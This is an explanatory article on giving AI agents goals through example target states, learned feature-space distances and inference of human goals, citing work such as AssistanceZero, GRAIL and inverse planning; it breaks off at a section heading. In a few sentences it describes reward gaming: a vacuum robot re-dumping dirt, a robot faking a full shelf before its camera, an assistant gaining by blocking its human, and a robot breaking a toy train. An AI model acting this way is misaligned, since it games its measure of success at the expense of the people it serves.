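# Specifying AI goals by example target states and distances in a learned feature space

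## What it means to give an agent a goal by example states

Specifying a goal by example states means giving a machine one or more examples of how the world looks when a task is done, often as photographs, instead of writing a formula that scores its behaviour. A learning algorithm turns the examples into a score, and the machine acts to raise that score. The method grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have tried the method mainly on real and simulated robots.

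For example, a robot with an arm and a camera records a person moving four mugs from a kitchen counter to a shelf. The robot should then be able to do the same job, although nobody tells it what the job is. It might use the last camera image, which shows the four mugs on the shelf, as its example of success.

### The basic terms

Hugging Face's *Glossary* for its reinforcement learning course defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial one. In the kitchen, the state includes the position of every mug, the dregs at the bottom of one mug and the crack on the far side of another. The observation is the camera image, which shows neither the dregs nor the crack. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it currently knows of the state.

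A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes learning as the search for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A utility function scores outcomes instead of steps. *On Goal-Models* (Richard Ngo, 2026) describes it as assigning a real number to any state of the world or any whole course of events. Engineers often use a utility over states as the reward at each step, so the two terms overlap in meaning in this literature.

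### Why people show success instead of writing it down

Reward functions are hard to get right. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a designer wants a clean floor but rewards a vacuum robot for picking up dirt, so the robot can keep earning reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up. Even a designer who avoids that mistake needs a way to compute the reward. A formula for "four mugs on the shelf" needs the mugs' coordinates, but a camera provides only pixels. Fu and colleagues note that practitioners have often resorted to motion capture or specialized vision systems to obtain the reward.

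At first sight, a photograph of the finished shelf avoids both problems. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, compare this approach with image recognition, where a car detector learns from training pictures rather than from a formula somebody wrote for cars. They also point out that people can give examples of success for tasks they could not perform the way the robot must. A person with two arms can provide examples for a one-armed robot, or find a suitable picture on the internet. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that in many settings, such as a maze, it is easy to recognize arrival at a goal but hard to judge progress towards it.

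But a single example also contains many details that nobody asked for. The photograph shows the mugs in a certain order with their handles pointing a certain way, and perhaps the robot's arm at the edge of the frame. The intended specification is what the person wants to be true, whether or not anyone has written it down. The goal set is the set of all states that satisfy this specification. The target states are the examples the agent receives, which are a sample from the goal set.

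*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measures how much success falls when an agent treats an example state as the whole goal, rather than as one of many acceptable states. The agents learned from recorded data in simulated tasks, some of which required a robot arm to move cubes. Under the usual training scheme, success means reproducing the entire example state, including the pose of the arm and the velocities of its joints. The alternative scheme gives each example a list of zeros and ones marking which variables count, and ignores the rest. With this change, success rose from 24.5 to 55.0 percent, averaged over the manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms. In a simple point maze, where the state holds almost nothing irrelevant, the change made almost no difference (47.2 against 47.5 percent). The result is good evidence that overly literal goals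 hurt performance. The scheme is still hard to apply in the kitchen, because somebody has to specify at test time which variables count, and a camera image has no separate entry for "position of the mug" that a person could switch on or off.

### The procedure in four steps

Getting from the person's behaviour to the robot's takes four steps, and a different error can enter at each.

1. Obtain target states. A person supplies them directly, or the robot works out from the person's behaviour which goal the person is pursuing, which is goal inference. The error here is a misidentified goal, one that fits the behaviour but is not the one intended. Perhaps the person only wanted a clear counter, and the shelf was the nearest free surface.
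2. Check them. The person looks at the proposed target states and approves or rejects them. The error is approval of an example that leaves out something the person cares about, such as whether the mugs are clean.
3. Build a measure of success. A model learns to score any state against the approved examples. It may score badly: a shelf with three mugs may come out closer to the example than a shelf with four mugs in different light.
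4. Optimize the measure. The robot learns a policy by trial and error, or it searches for a good plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what state will follow from a sequence of actions. The error is exploitation, in which the optimizer reaches a high score through the scoring model's mistakes. A robot might hold a mug close to the lens so that it appears to stand on the shelf.

Doing a later step well does not fix an earlier error. Suppose a person wants a clear counter, but the robot's goal is taken to be "mugs on the shelf." Even if the robot measures and optimizes that goal perfectly, it will take a mug out of someone's hand to shelve it.

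### Three forms of the measure

The simplest measure is an indicator. Write G for the goal set and s for a state:

U(s) = 1 if s is in G, and 0 otherwise.

Since an exact match almost never happens in a continuous world, designers count any state within a small distance ε of the goal as success. Florensa and colleagues end each attempt as soon as the agent enters this goal set, so the total reward of an attempt is either 1 or 0. A policy's expected reward then equals its probability of reaching the goal within the time allowed. But the agent gets no reward before it reaches the goal. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) observe in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learns nothing from failed attempts, and that nearly all attempts fail at the start of training.

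A second form replaces the yes or no with a probability:

U(s) = p(e = 1 | s),

where e = 1 means that the state s counts as success. A success classifier, a model trained on example states, usually supplies the number. This suits a robot with a camera, which never receives direct word from the world that the job is done and has to estimate it. Examples of success do not fix the probability by themselves, however. Eysenbach and colleagues show why with Bayes' rule:

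p(e = 1 | s) = p(s | e = 1) · p(e = 1) / p(s).

The examples can be used to estimate p(s | e = 1), how often a state turns up among the successes, but not p(s), how often the person was in that state at all, successfully or not. Eysenbach and colleagues use tidying as an example. A person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's own practice mostly involves the shelf near the ground. If the algorithm estimates p(s) from the robot's practice, as earlier methods implicitly did, it will rate the high shelf as more successful than the low one, although the person may have been equally happy with either.

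The third form is a distance. An encoder f, which is a neural network, turns an observation into a list of numbers, the embedding. The space of all such lists is the learned feature space. With d for the distance between two embeddings and g for a target state,

U(s) = −min over g of d(f(s), f(g)).

Here f(s) is the embedding of the robot's observation of s. The formula finds the target state nearest to the current state in the feature space and returns the negative of the distance to it, so the best possible score is zero. Because the formula uses the minimum distance, if one photograph shows the mugs on the upper shelf and another shows them on the lower, the robot can approach either. An average of the two could point to something in between that nobody wants.

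The encoder is needed because two similar arrangements of the world can differ enormously pixel by pixel, as Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. They trained one network to compress camera images into short lists of numbers and a second to rebuild the images from those lists. The reward was the negative distance between the list for the current image and the list for the goal image. Other designs learn a distance that estimates how many steps remain before the agent reaches the goal.

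Suppose the embedding has just two numbers, the first tracking how many mugs stand on the shelf and the second how bright the room is. (Real embeddings have many more numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) Two target states both show four mugs on the shelf, one in dim light and one in daylight, with embeddings (4, 1) and (4, 5). The robot starts in daylight with one mug on the shelf, at (1, 5). Its distance to the first target is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and to the second 3, so U = −3. If it shelves another mug, it moves to (2, 5) and U rises to −2. An indicator with a tolerance of 0.5 would have returned 0 both times, so it would not have shown that adding the second mug was progress.

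Suppose someone switches on a strong lamp after the robot has shelved all four mugs. The embedding is now (4, 9), the nearest target is 4 away, and U = −4, so the finished job scores lower than the shelf with a single mug did. This is a representation error, a mismatch between closeness in the learned feature space and closeness to what the person wants. The formula doesn't reveal the error because it gives a step in brightness the same weight as a missing mug.

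Distance can mislead even with a perfect encoder. Liu and colleagues describe tasks in which the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, so a reward for closeness traps it where every step lowers the reward. A robot may face this problem if it must take a large bowl off the shelf to make room for the last mug. Ngo raises a more general doubt. For a goal such as building a great cathedral, people may recognize which changes bring them closer to what they have in mind but still be unable to say how far a given cathedral is from it. Ngo thinks that steering towards a goal makes most sense when the agent is already near it. A distance measure still scores every state, and its scores are least trustworthy for states far from the goal.

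### Target states and success metrics

The word "goal" can refer to the examples or to the score. The LessWrong post *Two Notions of a Goal* separates target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from a success metric, the number that the agent maximizes. In the post, "success" means success from the agent's perspective, not from that of the person trying to direct it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines a goal as an embedding that represents it, paired with a function that measures progress towards it.

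In the kitchen example, the image of four mugs on the shelf is a target state and U is the success metric. The LessWrong post describes agents that start with a metric and come to pursue certain states by maximizing it. When a goal is specified by examples, engineers instead start with the states and construct the metric from them. The agent then pursues whichever reachable state the metric ranks highest, which need not be one of the examples. Under the distance form, every target state scores zero, the maximum, but so does every other state with the same embedding. If the encoder doesn't capture cracks in the mugs, a shelf of cracked mugs scores the same as the shelf in the photograph.

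### End states and whole trajectories

Example states differ from demonstrations, which record how somebody did the job from beginning to end. A robot that imitates a demonstration tries to reproduce the person's actions. Yu and colleagues note that the quantity and quality of demonstrations limit what such training can achieve. Fu and colleagues describe the difference as showing how to solve a task versus showing the desired outcome. A robot given only the outcome may carry two mugs at once or take a route that no person would take.

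That freedom can cause problems, because an end state doesn't show what the agent should avoid on the way. A robot that knocks a plate off the counter while shelving the mugs still matches the photograph if the camera points at the shelf. The photograph also doesn't show when the goal has to hold. Fu and colleagues distinguish between requiring an event at every time step, at one chosen moment, and at least once during the attempt. Under the last requirement, a robot that shelves the mugs and then knocks them down has succeeded. The designer therefore has to choose the requirement separately from the examples.

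### Origin in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

The idea of giving an agent a goal state instead of a reward goes back at least to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning. Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that the algorithm names the goal explicitly, has no reward function, and estimates the expected number of steps from any situation to any other. Each move therefore improves the estimates for every possible goal, and when goals changed, the method needed about a tenth of the data that standard reinforcement learning needed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, traces the idea through Horde, a 2011 architecture that could learn a separate predictor for each goal, to *Universal Value Function Approximators*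 (2015), in which Schaul, Horgan and colleagues trained a single function V(s, g) to estimate long-term reward from any state s for any goal g, with separate embeddings for the two. Hindsight relabeling then let agents learn from failed attempts by treating a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Nair and colleagues extended this framework to camera images in 2018. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues had robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects using goal images supplied by the experimenters, without any task-specific training or reward.

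## Inferring target states from what people do

The kitchen robot has a recording of a person moving mugs, but no statement of what the person was trying to achieve, so it has to infer the goal. The usual approach to goal inference assumes that people mostly do things that serve their goals. For each goal the person might have, a program predicts what someone with that goal would probably do and compares the prediction with the recording.

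In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe inferring a person's goal from their actions as the reverse of planning, which goes from a goal to actions. They were cognitive scientists who wanted to explain how infants and adults understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) offered the framework as a general account of how people infer mental states, including beliefs and desires. A machine can use the same mathematics to work out what its user wants.

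### Inverse planning with three candidate goals

The calculation needs a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the person has done anything, and an action model, which gives the probability of each action for a person with that goal. Bayes' rule combines them. For a goal g, observed actions a₁ to aₜ and the states s₀ to sₜ₋₁ in which the person took them,

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₀, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, g).

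The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from written descriptions, gets exact answers this way.

For the action model, most researchers assume that people are noisily rational:

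P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(s, a′, g)).

Here C(s, a, g) is the estimated minimum cost of reaching g from s when the plan starts with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ the person could take. Actions that start lower-cost plans are more probable, but every action is possible. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action, from acting at random at β = 0 to almost never making a mistake at a very high β.

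Suppose the person in the kitchen can put a mug on the high shelf, set it on the table beside the counter, or leave it on the counter. The candidate goals are mugs on the shelf, a clear counter, and mugs out of a child's reach. Somebody who wants the mugs on the shelf would still have to move this one there later if they chose the table or the counter, so both options take more effort overall. If β times the extra effort is 1.1 for each, the formula gives the shelf a probability of 0.6 and the alternatives 0.2 each. The probabilities are the same for somebody who wants the mugs out of a child's reach. For somebody who only wants a clear counter, the table is easier than the shelf, so the table gets 0.6 and the shelf gets 0.2.

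The robot starts with equal priors and watches two mugs go to the shelf.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Probability of shelving a mug | After one mug | After two mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs on the shelf | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Clear counter | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Mugs out of a child's reach | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from squaring the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.36, and dividing by their sum, 0.76. The clear counter is now unlikely, at about 0.05. The other two goals stay tied however many mugs the robot sees moved, because they predict the same moves. Only the prior could separate them here. A robot that knew a toddler lived in the house might start from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and would then end at 0.24, 0.03 and 0.73.

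β affects how fast the evidence builds up. Doubling it raises the 0.6 to 0.82 and lowers the 0.2 to 0.09, so two shelved mugs then count for as much as four did before. A robot that overestimates how consistently people act will therefore become confident too soon.

Once the robot has inferred a goal, it still has to pick a target state that satisfies it. The last image of the recording satisfies both leading goals, so the robot could use it without deciding between them. The two goal sets still differ, because a locked cupboard would keep the mugs from a child but would not satisfy somebody who wants them on the shelf.

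The update can also run after each action. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a program tracks how an animated character's movements change the odds of its possible goals, then chooses movements that make the character's goal clear to a viewer. People who know that a robot is watching could also choose movements that make their goals clear to it.

### Mistakes, beliefs and unlisted goals

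People's mistakes tend to have causes, but the noisily rational model treats every departure from the best plan as a random slip. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models people who plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. In one of the paper's games, a character needs keys to unlock the doors between it and a gem. In one recording, the character uses up its first key to get closer to the blue gem when it should have collected two other keys first, and it never reaches the gem. Methods that assume people can always reach their goals can't explain this recording, but the paper's program still identified the blue gem as the goal.

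The program keeps many hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It draws a random limit on how many future states the imagined planner examines, and extends a plan only when the recording runs past the plan's end. Hypotheses that fit the observations gain weight, and the program prunes the weakest, though it can bring back a discarded goal that later looks likely. Because it never works out a complete best plan for every goal, it often needed orders of magnitude less computation than the noisily rational method Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the approach to people who pursue the wrong goal by mistake or carry out a good plan badly.

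People can also be wrong about the state of the world. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore infers goals and beliefs together. Someone who carries a mug to a full shelf may well want it there and mistakenly believe there is room.

All these calculations need a set of candidate goals to compare. The program in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates candidates from the current state instead of taking them from a fixed list. In a game where players spell words by stacking lettered blocks, it proposes "pink" after a player puts i on n. When the player then puts t on p, "pink" becomes less likely and the program needs other candidates.

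### A hidden house in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The game takes place in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The human has the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan, based on the blocks already in place and what the human does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work of the same kind had used fewer than 20.

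The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in which each location holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Participants in an earlier study built the houses freely, and the researchers held some out for testing.

A house of this kind is a target state in a very literal sense, because it fixes the content of every location. The distance to it needs no learned features either. It is the edit distance d, the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn the current grid into the house. With θ for the house, and s and s′ for the grid before and after the two players act, the reward is

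R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct placement earns +1 and a wrong one −1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. The PPO assistant contributed nothing when paired with a simulated human that could finish 71 percent of a house in 200 actions on its own. The researchers think the reward was too noisy, because it depends on the human's moves as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements are mistakes, so it learns to leave the blocks alone. Adjustments to the training raised its share of the house to 7 percent. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own placements, which the researchers warn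 could be dangerous because an assistant could then gain by stopping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. Such a search needs to know what each move earns and what happens next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden house. The network therefore has four outputs:

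- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks;
- how much reward is still to come;
- the probability of every block type at every location of the finished house;
- what the human will probably do next.

The search uses the last two outputs to fill in what the assistant cannot see. It estimates the reward of a move by averaging over the predicted houses. For example, if the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at an empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a probability of 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. This is why the assistant can dig out a foundation early, when it knows little about the house, but has to leave the decorations until later.

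The network learns to approximate the posterior without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. The researchers know the true house during training, so they can train the network to give that house a high probability after each sequence of moves. The training houses serve as the prior, and the simulated human serves as the action model. With the same simulated human as before, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computation during use does not explain its lead over PPO.

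### The choice of human model

The assistant learns what people's moves mean from a simulated person, so it learns the wrong meanings if the simulation is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. They trained two, with PPO and AlphaZero, only to earn reward for building houses, and the PPO version approximates the noisily rational person of the formula above. Three more imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a skilled human helper. The last three use piKL, which combines an imitation model with search to look for moves that are both humanlike and useful.

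The table compares the two reward-driven models and the versions of the other two types that learned from all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the moves of real people building alone, which is higher when a model gives lower probability to the moves they made.

| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
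| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-driven models build far too fast and predict people badly. Imitation predicts people best one move at a time, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The piKL model is nearly as accurate and keeps a human pace. When the group trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-driven models the worst. This is direct evidence against the standard assumption of inverse planning, at least in a task with thousands of small choices, where people have habits that no cost function includes.

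### Results with simulated and real people

For the main comparison, the group used AssistanceZero to train an assistant with the piKL model and tested it on houses it had not seen. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26 percent of the house. The group also tested supervised fine-tuning, the first step in turning a language model into a chatbot. They trained a network to predict a builder's moves and then to imitate a human helper. That assistant built 3 percent of the house, and the human still needed 241 actions. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because its assistant was tested with the same simulated human it had trained with.

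A study with 16 real people is therefore more informative. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were, in varying order, alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human helper. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked on how it learned from corrections. In one example from the paper, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra layer.

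It is the best evidence so far that a machine can infer a detailed target state from behaviour and help before it is certain what that state is. However, the participants' task was unusually easy because they could consult a block-by-block plan of the house. They always knew exactly what they wanted, and every difference between the grid and the plan counted as an error. People tidying a kitchen have no such plan and would accept many arrangements.

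### Learning how people pursue each goal

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) also replaces the assumption that the person is rational with a learned model of the person, and applies this to recognizing a goal from the beginning of a recording. In its example, a person leaves home for either the grocery or the office. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, and the person always takes the one that goes north through the park. One day the person sets out to the east. East is an efficient start for both trips, so an observer who assumes only efficiency cannot tell where the person is going, but one who knows the person's usual route to the grocery concludes that the person is going to the office.

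GRAIL trains one policy π for each candidate goal g, by imitation of recordings of people or agents pursuing that goal. Detours and habits in the recordings become part of the policy. Given a new, incomplete recording, it scores each goal by how closely the policy's actions match the observed ones,

score(g) = −(1/T) · Σ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

where T is the number of observed actions, and it picks the goal with the highest score. The comparison method, GRAQL, learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error and matches the recording against that.

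One test resembles the park example. A simulated walker in a small grid world with two goals always prefers one of several equally short routes. GRAIL identified the goal every time from the first 20 to 40 percent of a walk, while GRAQL did no better than chance. In another test, the walker made pointless turns before every step. With six candidate goals and 30 percent of the walk visible, the simplest version of GRAIL reached an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.57 for GRAQL. (F1 combines false identifications with missed ones, and 1 is perfect.) When the walker behaved efficiently, GRAQL scored 0.87, which was better than the simplest version of GRAIL at 0.79 but worse than a more elaborate form of imitation at 0.92.

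So a learned model of the person helps when the person has habits, but it can do slightly worse when the person is efficient. GRAIL also needs recordings already sorted by goal, and in the grid world it trained on seven per goal. To recognize that somebody is making the kitchen safe for a child, it would need recordings of people doing so, labeled with that goal. It always outputs one of the goals on its list. The researchers programmed the habits in these experiments, and real habits may be less regular.

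### Reading preferences from the state of the world

A robot may arrive too late to watch the person act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that the state of the room is still evidence of what people want. If a household robot finds an unbroken vase in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot told only to reach the far door should also go around it.

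Using a room's current state as the target and penalizing every departure from it can lead a robot to do damage. Shah and colleagues tested this rule in a small grid world with a toy train running on a track. The robot first broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The rule did not distinguish between things the resident, Alice, had kept a certain way and things that merely happened to be that way.

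Their own method asks how Alice must have acted for the room to look as it does. It describes her preferences by a list of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the observed state s₀ is a sum over all the histories that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over histories that end in s₀.

The program assumes that Alice is noisily rational and searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable. In the toy train world, it penalized broken trains and gave no weight to the train's position, because the position doesn't help explain the scene. In another world, it found two apples in a basket near some trees and picked more, although nobody had given it a task.

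The method fails when Alice's past actions give no evidence about a preference. In one room the vase stood far from any path she would have taken, so the fact that it was intact didn't show that she wanted it intact, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers made the program uncertain about where Alice had started, it also considered histories in which she passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. The inference also depends on the assumed length of the history. Picking two apples suggests that Alice likes apples if it took her a few minutes, but that she hardly cares about them if it took a whole day. Some inferences are odd. In a scene where a battery had disappeared into a running train, the program inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also disliked batteries, since the scene fits both.

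These worlds were tiny, and the researchers wrote their features by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated bodies with many joints, which have too many possible histories for a program to list. They trained networks to run the simulation backwards from the observed state, predicting the previous action and state at each step. The program then runs the simulation forwards from the predicted past, choosing actions according to its current estimate of the preferences. Features that are more common in the backward runs gain weight, and the adjustment stops when the features are equally common in both directions.

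A neural network learned the features too, but from other data. Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state holds too little information to teach a network both what the features are and which ones matter. A network trained on that state alone could learn to reward only that state.

They also tried a shortcut, close to the distance measure described earlier, that ignores the past and rewards the agent for having features similar to those of the observed state. The results were mixed. When a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run backwards, the shortcut scored 12,443 from a single example state, compared with 5,730 for the full method and 13,361 for a policy trained on the true reward. In balancing a pole, the shortcut scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full method scored 303. Only the full method came close to reproducing a cheetah that hopped on its front leg, though its version sometimes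 fell on its back.

Running needed so few example states because each one included the speed of the body and of each joint, which a photograph would leave out. A single state of a running cheetah therefore already contains most of what defines running.

But a room is not always as its owner wants it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of someone who is too busy to clean his messy room. A robot that took the mess as a target state would make the mess again whenever someone tidied up, which is one reason to show people the inferred state before acting on it. The methods also assume a single person, whereas the state of a shared kitchen results from several people's efforts.

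### Inferring rules from finished arrangements

A robot can learn more from several finished arrangements than from one, because whatever varies between them is probably unimportant. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) use this in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* to infer rules about how objects should be placed relative to one another. These rules describe a set of goal states instead of a single target state.

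The rules are written in a small formal language with two relations between kinds of objects: lying apart in a given compass direction, and touching on a given side. The program first lists the rules that hold in every example. Many will hold by accident, so it scatters the same objects at random, counts how often each rule holds, and discards any rule whose probability of holding by accident in all the examples is 0.05 or more. Suppose 20 percent of mugs in random layouts touch another mug. If all four mugs do so in each of two photographs, the probability of an accident is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million, and the program keeps the rule. If 90 percent of randomly placed mugs lie to the left of the kettle, the same calculation gives 0.43, and the program discards the rule that mugs lie to the left of the kettle.

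The researchers tested this by having 35 people pack red, green and blue rectangles into an on-screen box. Each participant saw eight finished boxes that followed 12 rules, without being told the rules, and then packed eight boxes in the same style. Afterwards the participants described the pattern in their own words and, after an introduction to the formal language, in that language too. The table shows the share of participants credited with the rules under each method.

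| Rules | Inferred from packed boxes | Stated in own words | Written in the formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the colours relative to each other | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object fits into a corner | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects lie inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Almost nobody mentioned that the objects belong inside the box, yet most people's boxes showed it. Participants also saw two new boxes that a computer had packed, one using rules inferred from their examples and one using the rules they had written. They agreed that the box packed from the inferred rules matched their own boxes, and disagreed that the one packed from their written rules did.

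The result supports showing a goal over describing it, with some reservations. The participants were new to the formal language, so their trouble with it is unsurprising. The gap between the boxes and plain words is more interesting, but judging whether a sentence expresses a given rule is subjective, and a human helper would have put the objects in the box without being told. The participants were also copying someone else's pattern, so the study measured how well examples convey a pattern, not how well they reveal what a person wants.

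The method handles only flat rectangles, and it infers only rules that hold in every example. If a person keeps the large mugs on the left in nine photographs but runs out of room in the tenth and puts one elsewhere, the method doesn't infer the rule about large mugs.

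## How the wrong goal is inferred

After watching a person put two mugs on the shelf, the kitchen robot could not tell whether the person wanted them on the shelf or out of a child's reach. If the person is childproofing the kitchen and the robot infers that the goal is to put mugs on the shelf, it has misidentified the goal, even though it calculated correctly and the person tidied sensibly. A robot can also infer the wrong goal because it makes wrong assumptions about how the person plans or what else the person could have done, or because it mistakes a step towards the goal for the goal itself.

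### Goals that predict the same behaviour

Watching more mugs go to the shelf will not show which goal is right, because both goals predict the same moves. Researchers call this unidentifiability, and it is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) repeats Amin and Singh's distinction between two kinds. Representational unidentifiability is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two goals recommend the same behaviour in the situations observed but different behaviour elsewhere. An observer can remove it by watching the person in enough other situations, provided the person acts optimally in them.

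The tie between the mug goals is experimental, so the robot needs to observe a different kitchen to break it. Suppose a low cupboard with a child lock replaces the table beside the counter and is as easy to reach as the table was. Somebody who wants the mugs on the shelf still puts a mug there with probability 0.6, and puts it in the cupboard or leaves it on the counter with probability 0.2 each. Somebody who wants the mugs out of a child's reach can now achieve that with less effort by using the cupboard, so they choose the cupboard with probability 0.6 and the shelf with probability 0.2. These probabilities are the same for somebody who only wants a clear counter.

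| Candidate goal | After two mugs | Third mug goes to the shelf | Third mug goes to the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs on the shelf | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Clear counter | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Mugs out of a child's reach | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

One mug breaks the tie either way, unless the person leaves it on the counter, which all three goals make equally likely.

The robot can also work out in advance that the new kitchen is worth watching. It expects the third mug to go to the shelf with probability 0.39, to the cupboard with probability 0.41 and nowhere with probability 0.20. On average, its best guess will be right with probability 0.39 × 0.73 + 0.41 × 0.69 + 0.20 × 0.47 ≈ 0.66, whereas in the old kitchen the figure would stay at 0.47. A robot that can ask for a demonstration should therefore ask for one with the cupboard available. But both goals must already be on its list,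 because otherwise it has no reason to think that a cupboard matters.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The cupboard test also relies on knowing how somebody with each goal would act. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this is the hard part by imagining that every other difficulty was solved. In his "easy goal inference problem", a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains how generous such an assumption is, since researchers could put someone in any simulated situation, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do.

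Christiano considered even this version far from solved. A program designed only to predict the person accurately will imitate them, mistakes included. Doing better than the person requires a way to identify the mistakes. Predictive accuracy doesn't provide one, because the table records only what people do. Treating mistakes as random slips works well enough for narrow tasks such as driving between two places. Christiano doubted it would work for designing a city or running a company, and thought describing how people fall short of rationality would probably be as hard as describing all of their behaviour.

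A robot that puts mugs away as well as its owner is already useful, as is a car that drives as well as a person. Inferring the goal becomes a problem when the robot should do better than the examples it saw. If the owner always leaves one mug sticking out over the edge of the shelf, the robot has to decide whether the owner was careless or wanted to keep a favourite mug within reach.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans showed how a wrong model of human mistakes leads a program to infer the wrong goal. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper, a tedious task. The work takes the same effort on any day, and finishing late is slightly less rewarding than finishing early. If Alice were rational, she would write it on the first day or never. Instead, she waits until the last day. One program models her as rational except for random slips. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very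 high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the program attributes all her behaviour to slips, and its estimate is about as uncertain as it was at the start. A second program, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate effort, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Building known biases into the model helps, as the programs for short-sighted planners in the previous section did. But it only helps with biases that somebody has thought of, and predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which are missing. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on day 100. A program that infers that this person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that infers the correct goal but gets the plan slightly wrong may well predict less accurately.

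### Behaviour and simplicity do not settle the matter

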